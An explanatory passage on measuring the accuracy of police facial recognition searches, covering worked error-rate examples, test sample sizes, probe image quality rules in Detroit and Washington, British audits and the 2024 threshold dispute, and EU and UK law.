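| Reviewer picks a wrong person from a list without the mate (W) | 5% | 20% | 30% | |
| True leads | 132.3 | 147 | 2.5 | 281.8 |
| False leads | 7.7 | 78 | 28.5 | 114.2 |
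| Share of leads that are false | 5.5% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

For each type of image, with n searches and a share g of people in the gallery,

true leads = n × g × L × P

false leads = n × (1 − g × L) × W.

For the degraded images, the gallery contains 300 of the 600 people. The algorithm lists 210 of them (70%), and the reviewer correctly picks 70% of those, giving 147 true leads. The other 390 lists do not contain the person sought, because the gallery has no picture of that person or the algorithm missed it. The reviewer picks a wrong person from 20% of these lists, giving 78 false leads.

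The force would get about 282 true and 114 false leads, so 29% of the names its investigators receive would be wrong. For clean probes alone, 5.5% would be wrong. A technology test with clean photographs would correctly show that the algorithm lists 98% of the people it should.

To see which stage matters most, one can improve each in turn and leave the rest alone.

| Change | True leads | False leads | Share of leads that are false |
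|---|---|---|---|
| None | 282 | 114 | 29% |
| Algorithm always lists the mate if the gallery contains it | 370 | 83 | 18% |
| Reviewer always picks the mate if the list contains it | 362 | 114 | 24% |
| Operators submit no substituted images | 279 | 86 | 23% |
| Reviewer picks a wrong person from only 5% of lists without the mate, whatever the image | 282 | 32 | 10% |

How the reviewer handles lists without the mate has by far the largest effect on false leads. Even a perfect algorithm leaves 83 false leads, because it cannot list the 500 people who have no picture in the gallery. A better algorithm would still help, since it produces 88 more true leads. The substituted images do more harm than good, adding two or three true leads and about 28 false ones.

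This ranking depends on the invented rates, especially the share of people sought who are in the gallery, which the police don't know for their own searches. With the other rates unchanged, 16% of leads would be false if the gallery contained 80% of the people sought, and 56% if it contained 20%. A test should report results separately for people inside and outside the gallery, so that readers can work out the share of false leads for whatever proportion they think realistic.

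### How many cases would it take?

A small test can easily find no errors. If each search has a probability p of ending in a false lead, and the searches are independent, the chance that n searches produce none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what ISO/IEC's standard calls the Rule of 3, testers who see no errors in 300 independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1%. With only 60 error-free trials, that upper limit rises to 5%, which would do little to reassure a force that makes thousands of searches a year.

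The Idemia algorithm produced no false positives in 3,914 searches, so by this rule its error rate is no more than 0.08% for photographs and a gallery of this kind. But the photographs came from only 401 people, and two photographs of the same person are not independent. If each person counts once, the limit rises to about 0.75%. Both figures assume that the testers fixed the threshold beforehand.

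Measuring an error rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. Under the standard's Rule of 30, testers need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate. At the rates in the worked example, that would take 850 searches for people who are not in the gallery: 600 clean, 150 degraded and 100 substituted. An equal number of searches for people who are in the gallery would bring the total to 1,700. If the force accepted a margin of 50%, 11 errors would be enough, and the total would fall to a little over 600.

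The number of operators and reviewers matters too. If three reviewers handled all 1,700 cases, the test would measure those three people very precisely but provide little evidence about their colleagues. Testers also control only the footage. They can stage more good footage to get more clean probes, then weight the results by the mix in the log, but they can't decide when an operator submits a lookalike's portrait. If operators rarely do this, the test's margins of error for those searches will be wide.

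### Why search statistics cannot replace the test

Police forces already have figures from real searches, which cost nothing extra and need no staging, though there are limits to what they can establish. In 2023–24, Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches, and 81 produced a match, 57 in the Police National Database and 24 in the child abuse image database.

A force could record 81 matches with either a perfect search or a dreadful one. The search would be perfect if the galleries contained only 81 of the people sought and reviewers found every one. But the force would also record 81 matches if the galleries contained 2,000 of the people sought and reviewers found only 50 of them and named 31 innocent people.

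The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner concluded from the low match rate that the technology has limited use in practice. The rate does show that searches rarely help an investigation, but it does not show that they were inaccurate. The review also found that Police Scotland had no data on false positives or false negatives and did not audit its face searches. Many Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were too heavily compressed for the database to search. Some of the 98% without a match were therefore probably people whom the police had photographed but the software could not find.

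More matches aren't necessarily better either. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British forces lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Removing false matches should reduce the number of suspects, although a stricter setting also loses some true matches. In the worked example, if reviewers became twice as likely to pick a wrong person, a force's leads would rise from 396 to 510 per 1,000 searches, which would look like progress on a chart of search results.

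Police forces would find some of the false leads if they recorded whether each lead ended in a conviction, a confirmed alibi or nothing. They still wouldn't find the misses, because nobody follows up a search that returned no name.

Live data are still useful for noticing change. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting -- Part 6* (2012), the standard for operational tests, sets out what data a working system may keep so that its owners can monitor it. In a second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia algorithm, the Home Office promises to monitor how well the new national service works in use and how fairly it treats different groups. Adding staged cases to the ordinary workload would give this monitoring a set of searches with known answers, which it otherwise lacks.

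### Cost, privacy and best behaviour

A test of this kind takes more work than a batch run on stored photographs. If each of the 1,700 cases took two hours of police time, the test would need 3,400 hours, or roughly two people for a year, not counting the staging. That is a lot for one small force, but British forces together make about 25,000 searches of the national database each month, according to the Home Office, so the test would equal about 7% of a month's searches. Forces could also share the footage, as long as operators do not see the same volunteers often enough to recognise them.

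Privacy is harder to settle. The volunteers can consent, as the National Physical Laboratory's did, but the people in sampled casework and in the gallery cannot. Analysts inside the force could record the type and quality of each sampled image and then delete it, so no picture has to leave the building. Searching a sealed copy of the gallery would reduce the danger of a staged lead reaching an investigator, but operators would notice the difference, and the test cases would no longer be blind. The force would have to decide whether knowing its error rate justifies running extra searches against people who have done nothing to prompt them. The case for testing seems strong, because the force already runs real searches against these people without knowing that rate.

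Operators who know that someone is watching will probably take more care. They may reject a poor still they would normally submit, or spend twenty minutes on a comparison that usually takes five. The disguised cases partly avoid this problem, and comparing them with the openly staged ones measures it. If 20% of the openly staged cases for people outside the gallery led to a false name, and 30% of the disguised ones did, the ten-point difference would be the effect of being watched. Some operators will still spot a staged case, for example because the crime report has no history, so the testers should ask them afterwards which cases they suspected.

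The results would apply mostly to the agency tested, because reviewers in another force have different training and their error rates could be far higher or lower. Differences in the input mix are easier to adjust for, because another force can put its own mix into the formula. With the rates from the worked example, a force that submitted 800 clean, 150 degraded and 50 substituted images would have 12% false leads instead of 29%. But a judge or police chief needs results for their own agency, and NIST's figures, which are the same for every customer of an algorithm, don't describe how any of them uses it.

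Test results also go out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version the laboratory tested dates from 2020, and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. A force could rerun the saved inputs through each new version within days. This would not be a complete retest, because operators react to what the software returns and might edit less with a better algorithm.

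### Joint tests and algorithm-only tests

The idea of scoring people and software together also exists outside policing. In 2025 Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and the testers score the joint result. They argued that benchmarks excluding people encourage developers to build systems that replace people instead of helping them. The Oxford chatbot trial was a test of this kind.

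Cuellar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about face search from their experiment with synthetic faces. They write that an algorithm's accuracy is not enough and that researchers must also study how people use it, including how they manipulate the images. Their own experiment had no operators, so they leave this work to others.

Algorithm-only tests have advantages that joint tests lack. They are repeatable, so a difference between two suppliers' results comes from the algorithms and not from a tired reviewer. They can also measure very rare errors. To show that an algorithm falsely matches fewer than one pair of strangers in a million, testers need about three million independent comparisons without an error. A computer can do that quickly, but a reviewer who spent a minute on each pair would need about 50,000 hours. When a joint test gives a bad result, separate measurements of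 the algorithm also help to find the cause.

A joint test would also produce a collection of images that operators had chosen, cropped and edited, each with a known answer. If the volunteers agreed, NIST or the National Physical Laboratory could add these images to the collections they use to compare algorithms. Suppliers would then compete on the kinds of pictures that police submit, as well as on photographs with 200 pixels between the pupils.

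## Can rules and quality checks keep unsuitable images out?

A police force can forbid its operators to search with actors' portraits without running a test first. It can also have software refuse pictures below a set quality, and keep records that let outsiders see what operators submitted. A written rule can exclude a sharp portrait of the wrong person, which a quality score cannot. The advantage of software is that it applies the same standard to every blurred still. Rules and software both depend on somebody checking what operators do.

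### Written rules

The Georgetown researchers who publicised the Harrelson search in 2019 also proposed rules for operators. Police should "stop using celebrity look-alike probe images", submit composites only to systems designed for them, and never paste another person's features into a picture. Each department should set minimums for pixel density and for the share of the face visible in the original, and discard any picture that falls short instead of repairing it. Reviewers should compare candidates with the original photograph, even if the operator only corrected its colours. The researchers proposed no figures for either minimum, and no police force had to follow their advice.

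Washington State turned part of this into law in 2020. Its police may not search with "a sketch or other manually produced image", and may not substantively manipulate an image in a way that conflicts with the vendor's intended use of the software. The Harrelson search might still be allowed, since an unedited portrait is neither a sketch nor a manipulated image. The law also lets vendors influence which edits are legal, although some vendors have promoted editing as a way to get more matches.

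Detroit's rules come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, which is included in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Before each search, an examiner in the police department's Crime Intelligence Unit must describe the quality of the probe image on a form. The examiner must reject the request if the quality is "unsuitable for Facial Recognition" or if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person pictured had a role in the crime. The suspicion rule does not mention lookalikes, but it would exclude Woody Harrelson's portrait because nobody suspected him of stealing beer.

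The quality rule is vaguer, because the policy gives no pixel count or other definition of "unsuitable". The stills in the Williams case were rated "poor" and the search went ahead. An examiner today could still decide that an image is poor but not unsuitable. The policy's limit on crime types would have stopped that search more reliably, because Detroit now allows face searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion, and Williams was accused of stealing from a shop.

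Operators in Detroit may still edit images, but they must disclose the edits. The report on each lead must show the probe image "in both its original form and with any enhancements" and list anything that could make the result less reliable, such as low light or a face turned away. Detectives must attach the report to any warrant request, so a judge would see the image. In Williams's case, his lawyers alleged that the request for his arrest did not mention the image's quality.

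| Type of image | Georgetown proposals, 2019 | Washington State law, 2020 | Detroit policy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike's photograph | Forbidden | Not clearly covered | Excluded in effect, since the person shown must be a suspect |
| Composite | Only in systems designed for them | Forbidden | Not clearly covered, but a search needs "a still image of an individual" |
| Edited photograph | No pasted features, and a record of every edit | No substantive manipulation outside the vendor's intended use | Allowed if the report shows the original and the edits |
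| Poor still | Discarded if below a minimum that each department sets | No minimum | Rejected if the examiner finds it unsuitable |

Detroit's policy has stronger enforcement than most. A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on every lead. Breaking the policy is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. The federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, until June 2028, and the city has agreed not to weaken the new protections during that time.

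Every week the police must tell the civilian Board of Police Commissioners how many requests they fulfilled, how many leads resulted, and how many searches produced no leads. They don't have to report rejected requests, so the board can't tell from these figures whether examiners ever turn an image away. The settlement also required an audit of arrests that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023. The auditors had to check whether independent evidence supported each arrest, but they were not instructed to assess the probe images.

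A rule without this kind of checking may change little. In New York, investigators reportedly kept using photographs of well-known people after department policy forbade it. British inspectors found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny.

### A minimum number of pixels

A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than the word "unsuitable". The range of 64 to 128 pixels between the pupils, mentioned earlier, comes from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic science standards.

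That is sensible advice for someone installing a camera, but as a cut-off for searches it would be severe and would reject some usable images. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, ArcFace was still right about 97% of the time at 30 pixels. A sharp frontal still with 40 pixels may be more useful than a 100-pixel one blurred by movement. Turning the head also brings the pupils closer together in the picture, so the same camera can record very different pixel counts for the same face.

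An operator can unintentionally get around a rule that requires a minimum number of pixels between the pupils. Enlarging a still fourfold turns 16 pixels into 64 but adds no detail. The minimum therefore has to apply to the original recording, before anyone crops, enlarges or enhances it.

### How software scores an image

A quality algorithm scores one picture at a time, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The deployer chooses a cut-off, and the software either refuses pictures that score below it or warns the operator.

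The simplest algorithms measure visible properties such as brightness, head angle and sharpness. To measure sharpness, the software can compare each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbours. At a sharp edge, the brightness might jump from 40 to 160 between two adjacent pixels, a step of 120. After blurring, the same edge might run 40, 70, 100, 130, 160, in steps of 30. A picture with few large steps is probably blurred, although it could show a very smooth surface.

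Other algorithms are trained to predict which pictures a face recognition system will match poorly. Developers take many pairs of photographs, where both show the same person and one is known to be good. If a pair gets a low similarity score, the other picture is probably at fault. A neural network then learns to predict such problems from that picture alone. The resulting quality score is closer to what a deployer wants to know, but it partly depends on the recognition algorithm used in training, and a picture that one algorithm fails to match may work with another.

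NIST tests software that gives images an overall quality score as part of its Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, the companion to the programme that tests face search. Suppose that recognition fails for 2% of same-person comparisons, each time because of one bad picture. A perfect quality score would rank those pictures lowest, so discarding the worst 2% would remove every failure. A worthless score would be no better than discarding pictures at random, and the failure rate would stay at about 2%. Real scores fall in between, partly because a comparison can also fail when the gallery photograph is 20 years old, which can't be detected by examining the probe image.

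The other part tests whether software can identify particular defects, such as underexposure or an uneven background. NIST's 2023 results covered 20 such measures, and each algorithm did well on some and badly on others. Many of these defects matter because passport rules forbid them. A passport clerk who gets a warning can take another photograph, but a detective working from an existing image of a thief cannot.

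Police can act on such a warning in one place, the custody suite, where staff can retake a poor picture while the person is still present. A check there might have revealed the compression problem in Scotland's custody photographs much earlier. Unlike rejecting probe images, checking gallery photographs this way loses no leads.

### What a stricter cut-off costs

Rejecting a poor image prevents any false lead it would have produced, but also any true one. The hypothetical police force from the earlier example makes 1,000 searches: 300 with clean images, 600 with degraded ones and 100 with substituted ones, such as a lookalike's portrait. Suppose a quality score splits the degraded images into a better and a worse half. The better 300 produce 102 true leads and 26 false ones, and the worse 300 produce 45 true and 52 false.

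| Policy | Searches | True leads | False leads | Share of leads that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 282 | 114 | 29% |
| Reject the worse half of the degraded images | 700 | 237 | 62 | 21% |
| Reject all degraded images | 400 | 135 | 36 | 21% |
| Reject the worse half, and forbid substituted images | 600 | 234 | 34 | 13% |
| Reject all degraded images, and forbid substituted ones | 300 | 132 | 7.7 | 5.5% |

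The first cut loses 45 true leads and avoids 52 false ones, which some forces would accept and others would not. Raising the cut-off until it excludes every degraded image loses another 102 true leads and avoids only 26 more false ones. The remaining leads are no more trustworthy as a group, because 21% are still false.

Substituted images pass every quality check. A publicity photograph of an actor is sharp, evenly lit and facing the camera, so it would score better than nearly anything a shop's camera recorded. As the earlier example showed, such images add far more false leads than true ones, so forbidding them offers the best trade-off in the table. The exact figures depend on the invented rates, but a quality score would fail to flag the actor's photograph whatever the rates were.

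Edited images pose a similar problem. Restoration software is designed to produce sharp, natural-looking faces, and a detective who pastes open eyes over closed ones removes a defect that the quality check might have caught. To keep operators from editing a rejected still until it passes, the check has to score the original image, not the edited one.

Software could also compare the submitted image with the original still and warn the operator if they seem to show different people, but operators submit a lookalike when the still is too poor for the algorithm, which would make this comparison unreliable too. A person who sees both pictures side by side can easily catch the substitution. Automatic checks are more useful for simple mistakes, such as the pictures with several faces that the British inspectors found, since software can count faces before a search begins.

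### Records of each search

A supervisor who sees only the submitted image may not know that the operator replaced the original. The Georgetown researchers therefore wanted police to keep every version of a probe image and give them to the defence, along with the candidate list and the defendant's rank on it.

Detroit has adopted part of this. Its form for leads has spaces for the original image, the image used in the search, the enhancements, and the number of candidates returned. Examiners must also state how many photographs of the chosen person are in the database and when each was taken. If charges follow, prosecutors and defence lawyers get access to this information, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

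However, the form has no space for the chosen candidate's rank or similarity score. In a case like Williams's, the defence could learn from it that the police held a more recent photograph of the suspect, but not that the older one had ranked ninth. The department must also keep an audit log for at least a year, with the user, date, case number and reason for each search, but the log need not include the candidate list. An auditor with only this log could tell that an officer had searched five times in one case, but not whether the officer had used five frames, five edits of one frame or photos of five actors.

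A complete record of each search, failed or successful, would include the original file, every submitted version, the settings, each candidate list with its scores, and the reviewer's decision. Failed searches matter because they show how many attempts came before the one that produced a name. Testers could also use these records to measure the mix of images that operators submit.

Keeping all these images and records conflicts with data protection law, which requires police to delete personal data they no longer need, because the images also show bystanders and people who turn out to be innocent. A force could delete the images after a fixed period but keep the pixel counts, quality scores, list of edits and number of attempts. Auditors could still follow changes in input practice, but nobody could rerun the old searches. If a case leads to charges, the force would have to keep the images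 until the appeals are over.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can inspect such records, and it has audited several police forces. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, a March 2026 post on its audits of the Essex and Leicestershire forces, the ICO called for clear policies, defined roles and better staff training. It also wanted all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes. Its examples of possible causes were the technology's design, its training data and the choice of people on a watchlist, but not the operator's choice of probe image.

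The regulator published its wider findings in August. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that it made 107 recommendations to the five forces it had audited, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The calls for appropriate image sources and clear records, mentioned earlier, could help expose a portrait taken from a Google search. But a rule about sources would not exclude a blurred still from a shop's own camera, because the camera is an appropriate source.

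High audit ratings are therefore weak evidence of image quality. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave the two forces its top rating for searches with recorded images. It found that they assessed every search afterwards and reported statistics to oversight meetings, which is more than many forces do. But the rating measures how well procedures comply with data protection law, and the published summary contains no error rates or figures on probe quality. Computer Weekly noted that the summary did not describe the individual recommendations either. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, Essex also received a high rating for searches with recorded images, but a lower one, "reasonable", for live face recognition.

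### When British police raised the threshold

Any check that removes false leads will also reduce the total number of leads, and police forces may resist it for that reason. A dispute over the Police National Database shows how quickly such resistance can arise. The dispute concerned the threshold for returning candidates, not the quality of probe images, but a stricter quality cut-off would also visibly reduce the number of leads.

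In September 2024, police chiefs learned that National Physical Laboratory tests for the Home Office had found the database's search algorithm more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. DIGIT reports that the laboratory later put the false positive identification rate at 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month.

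Wilding and Boffey obtained the council's documents, which set out the police reasoning. The council accepted that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias, but wrote that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

Police did lose leads: at the rate of 25,000 searches a month that the Home Office gave in 2025, a fall from 56% to 14% means that 10,500 more searches a month return no potential matches. An officer with no other way to identify a violent offender would have good reason to object. But the published documents do not show how many of the lost potential matches were correct.

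In the laboratory's tests with sharp photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of the true matches and removed practically all the false ones. If casework images behaved the same way, most of the matches that disappeared in 2024 were wrong people, and the police restored many false candidates. If true matches from blurred stills usually score much lower, the forces did lose many useful leads. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth because the actual thresholds are secret. The police could have found out by tracing a few hundred earlier searches whose candidates passed only the lower threshold and counting how many had led to a confirmed identification.

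Officers had more incentive to avoid empty searches than false leads, because they notice at once when a search returns nothing, while a false lead harms somebody else. Wilding and Boffey report that by November 2025 forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

The regulator could not object either, because nobody had told it about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing. The police chiefs had learned of it more than a year earlier. The Home Office says the police have since reissued their training and guidance, and that it has bought a new algorithm.

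Detroit cannot drop its new input rules in this way while its settlement lasts, even if detectives complain about lost leads, but a British force that set its own quality cut-off could remove it within a month.

### What the law requires of deployers

Article 26(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that any input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". Police searches that identify people from recorded images count as high-risk. The requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it for these systems to December 2027.

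The duty applies only "to the extent the deployer exercises control". A police force doesn't control the quality of a shop's camera, but it does control which frame an operator extracts, how the operator edits it and whether an actor's photograph replaces it. The article probably rules out the Harrelson search, because a portrait of somebody else is hard to call relevant to identifying a thief. It is much less clear whether the article rules out a blurred still, which is certainly relevant. The article sets no minimum quality, and "representative" describes collections of data, so it is hard to say what the word would mean for one picture.

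Other parts of the Act may matter more in practice. Where appropriate, providers' instructions must include specifications for input data, and deployers must follow those instructions. If a vendor specified a minimum resolution or excluded composites, its police customers would have to comply. Article 12 also requires these systems to be able to log the input data behind each search that led to a match. It does not require this for searches that found no match, so a compliant log could omit four edits of an image that failed before a fifth produced a match.

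The Act does not apply to British police, but they already have to assess the risks to people's data before using technology of this kind. The Metropolitan Police acknowledges this duty in its assessment for searches with recorded images. The government now plans a specific law. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised powers and obligations for everyone authorised to use face recognition, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

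The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the accompanying announcement, adds that independent testers must check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. The new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology if it breaks the rules. The announcement sets no standard for probe images. Bias testing would not reveal which images operators submit unless the tests included those images.

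The statutory code of practice that the government intends to develop with the new regulator could still include rules on inputs. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans but found them short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how national operational standards would emerge and whether the new body would have the resources and expertise to carry out audits. Until the code exists, British police forces can keep deciding for themselves whether a photofit or a heavily edited still is good enough to search with.
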